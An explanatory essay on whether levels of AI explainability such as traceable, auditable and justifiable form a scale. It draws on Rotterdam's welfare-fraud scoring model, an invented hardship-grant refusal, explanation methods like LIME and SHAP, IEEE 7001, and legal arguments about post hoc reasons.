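# Levels of explainability for AI decisions: justifiable, auditable, and the techniques that serve them

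## An automated decision and the questions people ask about it

An automated decision is one that a computer system makes, alone or together with a person who relies on its output. Public bodies use such systems to choose which welfare claims to investigate, and companies use them for loans, insurance and job applications. Explainability usually means how well people can understand the way a system arrived at its output.

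*Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) traces explainability research to the 1970s, when expert systems, programs made of hand-written rules, grew too complicated for their users to follow. Interest returned around 2016 because researchers needed tools to explain deep neural networks, the European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and industrial firms wanted to put AI into safety-critical products. These groups wanted different things from an explanation, and the vocabulary reflects those differences. "Traceable", "justifiable", "auditable" and "contestable" all name something people want from a decision, but writers disagree about what the words mean and whether they form a series of levels.

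### Three kinds of system

A scoring model takes a fixed list of facts about a case and returns a number. Rotterdam used one between 2017 and 2021 to rank the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by risk of fraud, and referred those in the top tenth for investigation. According to Lighthouse Reports, a journalism organisation that obtained the model, it runs 315 inputs, including age, language skills and caseworkers' assessments, through 500 decision trees. A decision tree is a branching series of questions with a value at the end of each branch. Each tree has up to nine questions and corrects for the errors of the trees before it. The program then combines the 500 values into a score between 0 and 1.

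Anyone who has the model file can read every question in it (at most 4,500) and rerun a case. But nobody can read off the reason for a score, because no single tree contains it. Some scoring models are less opaque. Lighthouse Reports later found that Amsterdam, which piloted a similar system in 2023, chose a type of model that prioritizes readability, with 15 inputs and a cut-off of 0.56.

Language models raise a different difficulty because people can read much of what they produce without learning how they produced it. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search step fetches passages from a collection of documents and adds them to the model's input, and the model then generates an answer that should rest on them. An observer can read the question, the passages, the answer and often a chain of thought, the intermediate text that the model writes before its answer. But the computation runs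 through billions of parameters, and the text does not reveal which passage, if any, drove the answer. Asking the model afterwards is little help. Debevoise's *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), a law firm's blog post, warns that the reply will almost certainly be inaccurate, though this is the lawyers' judgement rather than a measurement. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) more cautiously says that written reasoning need not reflect what caused the output and can persuade people anyway.

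An agent is usually a language model running in a loop. The model generates an action, such as a database query, other software carries it out, and the result goes back into the model's input until the model produces a final response. The execution trace records the actions, each tool's inputs and outputs, and timestamps, so people can in principle inspect the sequence of events. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) observe in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* that traces are often too long and complex for people without technical training to read. The trace also does not show why the agent chose a given tool at a given step. The difficulty of explaining a language model's output recurs at every step, and early mistakes can lead to later ones.

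### An invented case: the hardship grant

In this invented case, a council pays a hardship grant to people with a monthly income of up to 1,500 euros and savings of up to 6,000. One applicant earns 1,420 euros a month and has 5,200 euros in her own savings and another 1,100 in an account for her child. A risk model, an ensemble of decision trees like Rotterdam's, scores her application 0.62, and scores above 0.60 trigger a full check. A language model then retrieves the council's guidance, writes out its reasoning and returns a refusal on the ground that her savings total 6,300 euros.

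Her income is within the limit, and so are the savings she holds herself. The refusal depends on whether the 1,100 euros in the child's account count as hers.

The case contains two outputs that need separate explanations. The score of 0.62 sent her application for closer review but did not refuse her anything. Amsterdam's system divided the work in the same way. The Dutch government's algorithm register, overheid.nl, describes it as support for the caseworker who determines which applications deserve investigation. A flag still had consequences, since investigators could request bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes.

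### Explanations, true and false

An explanation is an account of how or why a system produced an output, and it can be false. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities that researchers often confuse: plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what produced the output. They imagine a program that explains a text classifier by highlighting random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better at their task with these highlights because the type of highlight reveals whether the classifier is right, even though the highlights don't show how it works.

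The stated ground in the hardship case, savings of 6,300 euros, is plausible, but one would have to test whether it is faithful. A developer could set the child's account to zero and rerun the language model several times, since its output can vary. If the refusals continue, the stated total cannot fully explain them. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simpler than the model always leaves something out, so in practice it need only be faithful enough for a given task or group of inputs.

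Most explanations of complex models are post hoc: a separate step produces them after the output. Often that step fits a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complex one. The surrogate's fidelity is the share of cases in which its output matches the original's. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that fidelity can never be perfect, because a perfect surrogate would make the original model unnecessary. At 90 per cent fidelity, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and a person who sees only her own explanation cannot tell whether it is one of them.

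Her other objection seems more serious. A surrogate can have high fidelity, matching nearly all of the model's outputs, and still be unfaithful because it uses different inputs. Most models that predict re-arrest take in age and criminal history, but not race. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate could reproduce many of the predictions with a rule about race. A defendant would then read that the model had scored him on his race, which it never received.

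Rudin prefers models that people can read in the first place. She reports that they often predict about as well as complex models on structured data with meaningful inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg want the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" to be tested like any other. But their example is attention, a component of neural networks that some researchers thought revealed a model's reasoning until later work cast doubt on this. The label is much safer to apply to a short list of rules, because the rules people read are the computation the model performs.

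Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation covers how a model works as a whole, while a local explanation covers one output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that features that matter across the whole model may not matter in a particular case, and vice versa. The council could publish a correct account of what usually raises a risk score, and the applicant would still not know what took hers past 0.60.

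### LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations

Ribeiro and his co-authors' method, LIME, makes many altered copies of one case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple model in which the copies closest to the original count most. The features with the largest weights in that simple model are the ones that most raise or lower the output for similar cases. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) demonstrates that the procedure itself introduces uncertainty.

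*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which gives each feature a number φ such that f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₘ, where f(x) is the output for this case and φ₀ is the model's average output. Each feature's number is how much the expected output changes when the feature's value becomes known, averaged over all the orders in which the values could become known. If the council's average score were 0.40, the numbers for the applicant's features would add up to 0.22. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes a later variant, Tree SHAP, which handles tree-based models like this one.

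A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the facts, ideally a small one, that would have produced a different output. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a loan applicant who earns £30,000 and would have received the loan with an income of £45,000. They designed the method to help the person affected understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time, without explaining how the model works internally.

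Under the council's limit, and counting the child's money as hers, the hardship applicant would qualify if the child's account held 800 euros instead of 1,100, because her savings would then total 6,000. This counterfactual is true of the system only if the language model also returns an approval when run again with the new figure. How much such a statement would help her in a dispute is a separate question.

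All three methods fit a single output from a known set of inputs better than they fit an agent. Chaduvula and colleagues compared LIME and SHAP with using a language model to grade complete execution traces against a list of behavioural criteria. On an ordinary classification task, LIME and SHAP gave stable rankings of features. On two agent benchmarks, they could show which broad qualities of a run, such as recovery from errors, went with success overall, but they could not reliably identify the constraint that a particular failed run had broken. The graded traces could identify that constraint, and they showed that inconsistent tracking of the task's state was 2.7 times more prevalent in failed runs. Because the grader was itself a language model, its labels need some checking.

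### Four questions about one refusal

"Why did the council refuse her?" can mean at least four things.

It can mean "what happened?", which is a question about the record: which figures went in, which version of the risk model ran, which passages the search returned, and what text came out. The applicant asks this in case a figure is wrong, and the caseworker who has to face her asks it too. Even this question can go unanswered. Auditors found that Rotterdam's residents could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, according to a story carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. A complete record would show the guidance in the language model's input and the figure of 6,300 in its output, but it would not establish the connection between them.

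The next question, why the system produced this output, is about that connection. Developers ask it when they need to repair a system, and a court may ask it when someone suspects discrimination. Debevoise argues that people should not expect more from a machine than from a loan officer, who could not list every factor behind her own decision or its exact weight. US credit law entitles a rejected mortgage applicant to the specific reasons for the refusal, but not to that level of detail. I think most lawyers would accept the comparison as a fair limit on how much detail to demand, but it does not excuse giving a reason that played no part in the output.

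Another question is whether good reasons support the refusal. The answer depends on a norm outside the computation, in this case the council's guidance. If a child's account counts as the parent's savings under the guidance, the refusal is correct, even if a rerun shows that the model's output depended on an irrelevant phrase in the application. But if the guidance excludes the child's money, the refusal is wrong, though "Her savings total 6,300 euros" may be a faithful account of what produced it. A court hearing her appeal would want to know which case applies, and the caseworker should want to know before the letter goes out.

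Official guidance does not always keep the two questions apart. The UK data protection regulator, the ICO, says in *What goes into an explanation?* that the primary aim of explaining a decision is to justify the result to the person it affects. Vineis and colleagues separate the questions more clearly, with a method that shows the process that led to an agent's answer but does not assess whether the answer is correct. The same distinction matters for the risk score. In an internal evaluation, Rotterdam found its model only 50 per cent more accurate at predicting fraud than random selection, so even a perfect explanation of someone's score would be a weak reason to send investigators to her home.

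The last question is whether an outsider can check any of this. It is mainly the auditor's question, though a court may need the answer just as much, and the council's own assurance cannot settle it. To examine Rotterdam's model from the inside, Lighthouse Reports needed the training data, the model file and the source code. Getting them took nearly two years, and Rotterdam was the only one of the dozens of cities it contacted that gave that much access. Data protection law kept Amsterdam from sharing individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had adjusted the numbers, but it had to take them partly on trust. The city also could not reproduce its own division of the data into training and test sets.

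## Do the levels of explainability form a scale?

Several groups of researchers have published levels of explainability, but none of them offers a scale that runs from "justifiable" up to "auditable", and no standards body seems to have issued one. Their levels roughly resemble a ranking of the four questions about the council's refusal, with the bare record at the bottom, then an explanation, then good reasons, and an outsider's check at the top. But the groups often rank different things, and where they rank the same things they disagree about the order.

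### Competing definitions

Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, reviewed research on self-driving cars and distinguished five terms that they say people wrongly use interchangeably. A system is interpretable if it is simple enough for a reasonably experienced user to understand its output and the causal process behind it. It is explainable if it also outputs an explanation, which may not match what caused the decision. A decision is justifiable if someone can explain why it was good, without necessarily explaining how the system computed it. A system is traceable if an external auditor can follow the causal chain from input to output. Transparency is broader than these four because it also covers documentation, standards and risk assessments.

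The review does not rank the five terms, but its definitions allow an explainable system to be much harder to understand than an interpretable one. For example, a short list of rules is interpretable without any explanation. A neural network with a module that writes explanations of its outputs counts as explainable, even if those explanations are false.

*The Need for Standardised Explainability* (Benchekroun, Rahimi and colleagues, 2020) ranks its terms as different levels of understanding, with explainability at the top. Interpretability concerns how a model behaves, auditability concerns whether it behaves as expected, and explainability concerns how it takes every decision. Explainability is the most demanding because users have to see how the model's parameters contribute to a decision and what those parameters represent. According to the paper, it also gives stronger assurance than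 auditability that the model behaves as expected.

*Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (Kirat, Tambou et al., 2022), which draws on French law and computer science, orders the levels differently. Traceability can rest on logging, while auditability goes further because a third party can check the model or its decisions. The paper does not explicitly rank auditability above explainability, but it describes auditability as a way of verifying explanations, so auditability can hardly be a weaker form of explainability.

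These two orders conflict because they measure different things. Benchekroun and colleagues focus mostly on how much people understand, and Kirat and colleagues on who can check. A company's engineers might understand every parameter of a model and never show it to anyone outside the company.

Kirat and colleagues also sort explanations themselves into levels. A descriptive explanation reconstructs each step that the algorithm performed, usually from a log file. A logical explanation gives the reason for each step. An argumentative explanation gives the ultimate reasons for the output, which are the data and the procedure. In their example of a vote, the result depends on the ballots and on how the procedure computes a majority. A voter can understand both without a log of how the software added up the ballots, so the argumentative level does not depend on the descriptive one. They note that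 argumentative explanations are hard to give for black boxes, because people cannot connect the input to the output.

Other authors use "level" to mean the audience. *Explainability in Context* (Bello, Bello and colleagues, 2025) describes three levels. The technical level is meant to make the explanation match the model, the human-centered level brings in people's expertise, and the social level makes the explanation understandable to non-experts, with help from a language model. Explanations become easier to read at higher levels, but the rewriting could also make them less faithful. *Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) lists faithfulness, usefulness, compliance, robustness, equity and auditability as separate aims, without ranking them.

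### Two meanings of "traceable"

"Traceable" is the hardest level to fit on a scale. Kuznietsov and colleagues call any system that relies on a black box untraceable, because nobody can follow the causes through it. Even a system made entirely of readable parts can be untraceable if it is too large. The council's risk model would probably be untraceable for that reason if it had hundreds of decision trees, like Rotterdam's.

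Kirat and colleagues treat traceability as a minimum to fall back on when nobody can fully explain a system. They draw on the ethics guidelines that the High-Level Expert Group on AI wrote for the European Commission in 2019. The group accepted that people cannot always explain why a model produced an output, and proposed traceability and auditability for those cases. It used "traceability" to mean good documentation of the data, how people gathered and labelled it, the algorithms, and the system's decisions.

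A neural network with a complete log is therefore traceable under only one of the two definitions. If a hospital's contract says "the system must be traceable", that requirement either rules out every neural network or just calls for good record-keeping, depending on the definition. The expert group's text is also inconsistent. Its definition of technical explainability requires that people be able to understand and trace a system's decisions, which makes tracing part of an explanation rather than a substitute for one.

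French legislators seem to have had the weaker meaning of traceability in mind when they revised the country's bioethics law in 2021. According to Kirat and colleagues, the government's bill provided only for the traceability of an algorithm's actions. Members of parliament added a duty of explainability so that users of these systems in health care could understand their general logic. They would probably not have needed the amendment if traceability had already meant following the causal chain.

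The weaker meaning of "traceable" suits more of the systems that councils and companies run. Below, a decision is "traceable" if people can follow its inputs, versions and steps afterwards, and "strictly traceable" if an external auditor can follow its whole causal chain.

### IEEE 7001: separate levels for each audience

The nearest thing to an official scale is IEEE 7001-2021, the *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*. IEEE, an international association of engineers, published it on 4 March 2022, according to the AI Standards Hub's catalogue. IEEE's general principle is that people should always be able to understand why and how a system behaved as it did. The standard covers software as well as robots.

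Explainability has no single scale. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes five levels for each category of stakeholder, from minimally acceptable to stringent. The categories are users, the general public, people who certify a system as safe, incident investigators, and expert advisers in legal proceedings.

*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft of the standard in which each level is a requirement, and an assessor simply determines whether the system demonstrably meets it. Level 1 covers what a well-designed system would normally have already or could easily add, and the higher levels go beyond normal practice. The paper gives abbreviated versions of two of the five sets of levels, for robots. The published standard may be worded differently.

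| Level | Users | Incident and accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual that sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident, for playback |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A log, with dates and times, of sensor inputs, user commands and the signals that move the robot |
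| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" in displayed or spoken text | The level 2 log, but in line with an open or industry standard and with high-level decisions added |
| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if … ?" | The level 3 log, with the reasons for high-level decisions added |
| 5 | No definition | The level 4 log, with tools that help investigators visualise it |

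Even within one standard, a higher level does not always include what the lower levels offer. The investigators' levels are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 also meets levels 1 to 3. In the users' levels, though, a designer may supply the simulation in place of the manual, and a robot could have a "why" function without either.

Winfield and colleagues apply the draft to RoboTED, a fictional robot teddy bear with a chatbot, cameras and motorised limbs. It meets levels 1 and 2 for users because parents get a manual that covers risks such as addiction and over-trust, and the manufacturer provides an interactive guide online. It meets level 1 for the public because it says it is a robot when it wakes up. It meets level 2 for certifiers because it has a safety certificate for electric toys and available descriptions of the system and its validation. It meets level 2 for lawyers because the manufacturer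 can show them an ethical risk assessment.

It also reaches level 2 for investigators, assuming the manufacturer has followed that risk assessment's advice and added a data logger. The original design had none, which made accidents almost impossible to investigate.

The result is a profile of the bear rather than a grade. If the bear crawled towards a staircase, the log would record what its sensors detected and how its limbs moved, but not the decision to crawl or the reason for it, since those belong to levels 3 and 4. The child's parents also couldn't ask the bear why it crawled there.

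Level 4 for investigators is hard to meet well, even though it sounds like the answer. The standard's drafters debated whether a plain log was enough or should come with an interpretation. An interpretation helps people understand the log, but the system has to generate it, which could introduce bias or error. The draft requires information to be honest, so an invented reason should not count. An assessor who finds a field called "reason" in the log would still have to test whether its contents are true.

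### A five-level scheme, from no explanation to conversation

In *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence*, Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2020) took the idea of levels from self-driving cars, which engineers grade from no automation to full automation. A Level 0 system gives no explanation, so people can only accept or reject its output. A Level 1 system gives one type of explanation, such as a heat map of the parts of an image that most affected the output. A Level 2 system adds an alternative, such as a written description, for people who can't understand the heat map. A Level 3 system also adapts its explanations to what its audience knows, so a therapist and a patient can get different explanations of the same treatment. At Level 4, people can ask follow-up questions and get clarification.

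Atakishiyev and colleagues placed LIME and SHAP at Level 1 and knew of no existing work at Levels 3 or 4. Language models can now hold that sort of conversation easily, which exposes a weakness in the scheme. Each higher level requires an explanation to suit its audience better, but not to be more faithful to the model. Suppose the council attached a chatbot to its risk model, and the chatbot invented reasons for the score of 0.62 in whatever vocabulary the applicant found easiest. The chatbot could reach Level 4, while a list of SHAP values computed from the model itself would stay at Level 1. Atakishiyev and colleagues say that a factually wrong explanation is inappropriate, but accuracy is not one of the attributes that separate their levels.

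They expect some future measure to confirm that explanations at a higher level are better, yet they warn readers not to conclude that a system with dialogue is better than one without. They call the components mostly orthogonal, so a system could have one without the others. In their table, each level keeps everything from the level below, but a designer could add the components in a different order. For example, a system could answer follow-up questions about a heat map without offering an alternative or knowing anything about the person asking.

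### Testing the ladder on the hardship grant

The levels form a scale only if each one entails all the levels below it. Any decision that meets the third level, for example, must also meet the first and second. One counterexample is enough to show that they don't form a scale, and small changes to the hardship case produce several.

Suppose the guidance counts a child's account as the parent's savings, which makes the refusal justifiable, but the council deletes her application, her bank statements and the system's logs a week after it sends the letter. The decision is still justifiable, because the reasons for refusing her are as good as they were before, but it is not auditable, because no outsider can check them. If the council had deleted only the logs, an auditor could still use the bank statements and the guidance to check the result, though not how the system reached it.

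Now suppose the guidance excludes the child's money and the council keeps all the records. An independent auditor looks at both accounts, reads the guidance the search returned, and sees that the language model added the two sums together. The decision is fully auditable, and the auditor finds that the council should have paid. Auditable decisions have to include bad ones, because otherwise auditing them would be pointless.

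A fully interpretable decision can be just as bad. The council could replace the whole system with a single published rule that every application arriving on a Friday is refused. Anyone could understand the rule and predict its results, and it would be traceable even in the strict sense. But it has nothing to do with hardship, and no sensible norm supports it. Its simplicity would at least let applicants see immediately what was wrong with it.

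The risk score is logged but unexplained. The council can store the input values, the model version and the branch the application took in every tree, but, as with Rotterdam's model, none of that reveals why the score was so high. Someone could run SHAP on the stored inputs later, but the explanation would come from SHAP rather than from the log. Kirat and colleagues would already call the log a descriptive explanation, so "unexplained" here means that the reason for the score is still missing. Similarly, according to the IEEE Standards Association, the event recorders in driverless cars showed investigators what went wrong but not why.

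Benchekroun and colleagues' ranking also requires every explainable system to be auditable, but some are not. Amsterdam's welfare model was readable, yet journalists still had to take some of the city's figures on trust. Benchekroun and colleagues may mean that a model is auditable if an auditor can get answers to specific questions about it. Even so, their examples of those questions include whether the model has security risks and whether it complies with data protection rules. Knowing how the model reaches each decision does not tell an auditor whether the company collected its data lawfully. An auditable system need not be explainable either, because an auditor can test a black box for bias by comparing its outputs for different groups of people without being able to explain any one of them.

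Some levels do entail others. If an outsider can audit how a system reached a decision, the decision must be traceable, because the auditor needs its inputs, versions and steps. A traceable decision need not be auditable, since the council might keep perfect logs and show them to nobody. Strict traceability, which lets an external auditor follow the whole causal chain, requires both that the process be auditable and that the system be simple enough for an expert to understand. So traceable, auditable and strictly traceable form a short scale, from weakest to strongest, as long as "auditable" refers to the process and not just the result.

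Justifiability has no place on that scale, because a decision can have good reasons behind it without being logged or interpretable, and can have every other property without any good reason behind it. Contestability does not fit neatly either, because an applicant with the right bank statement might overturn a refusal even if nobody could audit the system.

### Why ladders are still useful

The investigators' scale in IEEE 7001 passes the test for a simpler reason, which is that its drafters wrote the levels to be cumulative. Anyone can make a scale this way by defining each level to include the requirements of the one below it.

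There is a good argument for treating the levels as a scale. A regulator or buyer can require level 3 for investigators, and an assessor can check whether the system meets it. Neither could easily enforce a requirement that a system be "as transparent as possible". With defined levels, suppliers know what they have to build, and buyers can compare products without having to define transparency themselves.

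Winfield and colleagues illustrate this with nextVac, a fictional company that wants to sell robot vacuum cleaners to hospitals and care homes. Before designing the robot, the company writes a specification that includes level 3 for investigators and level 4 for lawyers. At level 4 for lawyers, it keeps complete audit trails for its quality management, ethical risk assessment and ethical governance. It decides against levels 4 and 5 for investigators, explaining that the robot has a limited number of behaviours and does not learn. Writing down the reasons is probably as useful as choosing the level, because a hospital that disagrees can see which reasons to dispute.

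The example also shows why a buyer should not automatically ask for the top level. More transparency can conflict with privacy, since an explanation of RoboTED's behaviour might reveal personal information about the child who owns it. Winfield and colleagues also cite research in which explanations made people over-confident in a model. They recommend using an ethical risk assessment to help choose the level for each group, and expect safety-critical systems to need higher levels than others.

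A minimum can also be too low to mean much. Under the draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so a robot with a good user manual and nothing else would qualify. That falls far short of the principle that people should always be able to understand why a system acted as it did. Winfield and colleagues say that simply claiming compliance would be misleading, and that the proper description gives the levels for each group. A buyer therefore has to specify both the group and the level.

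The council could likewise require its hardship grant system to give applicants a "why" function and investigators a log that includes reasons. But these requirements concern information, and a system could meet both while still refusing parents because of their children's savings. Someone has to read the guidance to find out whether it should refuse them.

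## Justifiable decisions: reasons that count in favour

A decision is justifiable if, given a norm and the facts, adequate reasons support the outcome and nothing defeats them. For the hardship grant, the norm is the council's guidance. The facts are what the applicant really earns and owns, even if the system received different figures. Savings above 6,000 euros are an adequate reason to refuse her, but a further fact could defeat that reason. For example, a court might have frozen the money, and the guidance might make an exception for frozen savings.

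Good reasons can exist before anyone writes them down, so a council can make a justifiable decision and then send a letter that gives no reasons. But no decision is justifiable without a norm to judge it by. Kuznietsov and colleagues tie justifiability to a definition of goodness, which depends on the field and on the ethical framework that the system's designers choose. That may work for a self-driving car, but it would be odd for the supplier of a benefits system to choose the framework, because the council already has rules about who should get the money.

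### Reasons to believe a prediction, reasons to accept a decision

Some researchers use "justification" to mean evidence that a prediction is correct. *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions* (Biran and McKeown, 2017) describes a program that presents this evidence in plain English. It works on linear models, which multiply each feature's value by a learned weight and add up the results. The program calculates a feature's effect, which is its weight times its value in this case, and its importance, which is its weight times its average value among training cases of the predicted class. If both are high, the feature is normal evidence for the prediction. If the importance is high but the effect is low, the program reports missing evidence, because a feature that usually supports this prediction hardly does so here. Features that count against the prediction are counter-evidence.

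Biran and McKeown tested the program on people betting on shares. A model used 23 features to predict whether a share price would be higher or lower after ten business days, and was right only 58.5 per cent of the time. Participants saw a prediction about an unnamed share, either alone or with a chart, a written justification or both, and then decided whether to buy. The justifications significantly helped people tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

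A similar program might show the council's caseworker that the score of 0.62 came without the frequent changes of address that usually go with high scores. The risk model isn't linear, so the program would first need an approximation like LIME's, with whatever errors that introduces. Knowing about the missing address changes would help the caseworker decide how far to believe the score, but not whether it is acceptable to act on it. Rotterdam's model used language skills as an input. A fraud prediction based on someone's poor Dutch could be correct and still be an unacceptable reason to search her home.

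*Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) summarises Henin and Le Métayer's view that justification concerns whether a decision is acceptable. An explanation transfers knowledge about the system to a person, while a justification appeals to something outside the system, such as a law or an ethical norm. Tajouri and colleagues illustrate this with a loan dispute in which neither side discusses how a model computed anything. A bank refuses the loan because the applicant's debts exceed 45 per cent of his income, and it cites its credit policy and the consumer credit law behind it. He replies that he has just found a permanent job, and the bank answers that the limit protects people from taking on too much debt and has to be the same for everyone.

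Tajouri and colleagues think a justification has to convince the person who receives it, but doesn't have to cite an external norm. They use Parcoursup, the platform that has handled French university admissions since 2018, to show how hard it is to convince people. Its designers say it complies with the law, which rejected applicants mostly don't dispute. The applicants believe a good student deserves a place on the course of her choice, and pointing to the law does not address that belief.

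People can dispute the norm as well as its application. But persuading someone is a poor test of whether a decision is justifiable, because people accept false reasons and reject sound ones. For example, the council's refusal is not justifiable merely because the applicant is too tired to argue.

### The argument for trusting a model that nobody can explain

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, argue that what matters to people affected by automated decisions is a right to a justification, not a right to an explanation. Their argument has roughly these steps:

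1. Understanding how something works is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting it.
2. Motivating reasons move someone to act, while normative reasons count in favour of an act.
3. People who ask for an explanation expect motivating reasons, and post hoc methods cannot supply them for a black box.
4. A justification needs only normative reasons, which people can supply without opening the model.
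5. So people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody can explain it.

The paper gives paracetamol as an example of trust without understanding. People have relied on it for decades, although researchers still do not fully understand how it relieves pain. People trust medicines because of clinical trials and because they believe the regulator cares about patients' safety.

This argument is convincing up to a point, but it relies mostly on paracetamol's trials, in which researchers can ask patients whether the pain has gone. Nothing that happens after a hardship refusal reveals whether the refusal was right, so the council would have to have people check a sample of decisions against the guidance. Rotterdam could run something closer to a trial, because an investigation either finds fraud or does not, and its model did badly. Paracetamol also isn't used to choose between people,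 so nobody has to ask whether it relieved one patient's headache and not another's because of their ethnicity.

To show that understanding is not sufficient, Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, transparent algorithm for organ donation queues. It weighs all the accepted factors properly, except that patients who drive a red sports car lose a tenth of their chance of a fair place. Anyone who understood this algorithm would trust it less, but that seems to me an argument for transparency as well. People could discover the rule about cars because they could read the algorithm. If it were a black box, they might go on trusting it, and testing its results would reveal the problem only if someone had recorded what the patients drove.

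The distinction between motivating and normative reasons comes from the philosophy of action. For example, John thinks he may have caught a blood-borne disease. He gives blood because the transfusion service will test it and tell him the result. He knows his doctor could do the same test, but he can't be bothered to go. His motivating reason fully explains what he did, but it is not a good normative reason, because he put other people at risk to save himself a trip.

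A model has no motives like John's. The nearest equivalent is its operative reason, meaning whatever in the inputs or the computation made the difference to the output. With that adjustment, the distinction still works well, and it matches the two questions of why the system produced the hardship refusal and whether good reasons support it.

### Can post hoc methods recover the operative reason?

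Babic and colleagues think that methods such as LIME and SHAP only rationalise an output. LIME approximates a curve with a straight line, which can touch the curve at one point but can't follow it everywhere, so the weights it gives to explain why one applicant didn't get a loan would be different for another. When people later learn that an explanation was unfaithful or unstable, they trust the system even less than before.

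Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare these approximations to Newton's physics, which is good enough for most engineering but breaks down at very large or very small scales. Similarly, if the language model in the hardship case follows the council's limit and counts the child's money, no single weight per euro can describe how that money affects the decision. Taking 200 euros out of the child's account would change nothing, because 6,100 euros is still over the limit, but taking out 300 would turn the refusal into an approval.

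These objections don't quite establish that operative reasons are out of reach. A line that describes the model only near one case may still describe it correctly there, and Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that experts who know where an approximation breaks down can use it to answer "what if" questions. The council can also set the child's account to zero and rerun the system, which needs no surrogate. Babic and colleagues favour readable models where these perform well enough, so they object to black boxes rather than to explanation in general. A fairer premise would be that post hoc methods give weak evidence of operative reasons.

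The weaker version still supports their argument. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that an approximation that holds for one decision is not evidence that the whole model is acceptable.

### The kidney queue

The premise that justification needs only normative reasons is harder to defend. Babic and colleagues imagine Tom, who needs a kidney and wants to know why an algorithm put him so low in the queue. A list of feature weights would not give him a moral reason. A justification would compare his need, his chance of a successful transplant and his expected survival with those of other patients. It might also rule out considerations such as race or religion, whatever the consequences.

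They then make the case extreme. Places 1 to 50 go to white patients in their fifties who are in poor health, and places 51 to 100 go to Black patients in their twenties who are in good health. Tom is Black and 57th. It is hard to see what could justify this ranking, but Babic and colleagues consider one possible justification, that a coin flip decided every place. They would accept a random process for handing out scarce vaccines in an emergency, though not normally for organs. They don't settle whether a justification should look at the process, the outcome or both, and expect the answer to depend on the context.

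The coin example is a problem for their argument. Coin flips and an algorithm that sorts by race could produce the same queue, with Tom in the same place. If the coin-flip queue is justifiable and the race-sorted one is not, nobody can tell whether Tom's place is justifiable without knowing something about how the system arrived at it. The operative reason is then one of the facts that the norm applies to. So normative reasons alone are enough only when the norm concerns results, such as how many patients survive. When it also forbids certain grounds for a decision, someone needs evidence about the grounds.

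### Reasons that arrive late

Babic and colleagues compare giving a justification to hearing an appeal. An American appeals court typically accepts the facts that the trial court found and looks for legal errors. It judges the reasons in the trial judge's opinion and does not ask whether she is a former prosecutor who secretly favours the police. Similarly, when a judge decides whether "navigable waters" in the Clean Water Act includes wetlands, her private wish to protect them makes her interpretation neither better nor worse. Babic and colleagues conclude that a justification is no weaker for coming after the decision.

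But a trial judge writes her own opinion before the appeal begins, while a black box produces no opinion to review. Someone who composes reasons for its output afterwards is more like a lawyer defending a government department, and American courts are much less generous to departments than to trial judges.

*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), a paper about what the record of a decision should contain, describes the rule that a court reviews a government agency's action only on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. The Supreme Court restated this rule in 2020 in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California*, a case about ending a programme that protected some immigrants from deportation. The agency could later elaborate on its original reason but could not add new ones, which the Court viewed with suspicion as "post hoc rationalization". The Court wanted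 to keep agencies accountable and to spare litigants and courts from having to respond to changing reasons. If an agency's explanation is too thin to review, a court asks the agency for a fuller one.

American law is less strict with courts than Babic and colleagues suggest. An appeals court can generally uphold a trial court's judgment for a reason the trial judge never gave. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to extend this rule to agencies, because a judge should not make a choice that the legislature left to the agency. A council that awards grants is much more like an agency than a trial court, so the stricter rule for agencies seems the better model.

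The rule on timing stops a dishonest official from waiting to see which reason she will need. It does not reveal her motives either, since she can write down a respectable reason on the day of the decision. Brandes adds that a record written later may be accurate, but readers can't tell it apart from a rationalisation.

European Union law also separates giving reasons from being right. Its courts treat a missing or inadequate statement of reasons as a procedural defect, whether or not the decision was lawful in substance. (Statutes give some people a right to reasons, which matters most when they want to contest a decision.)

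There is a good reply when a person makes the final decision. Suppose the caseworker reads the guidance, looks at both accounts and refuses the grant for reasons she writes down herself. Her reasons existed when the council decided, so how the language model reached its answer matters much less. According to Brandes, the legal scholar Cobbe has suggested that a named decision-maker in English law may need a way to show that she did not simply adopt a system's output. A caseworker who approves a hundred letters an hour would struggle to show this.

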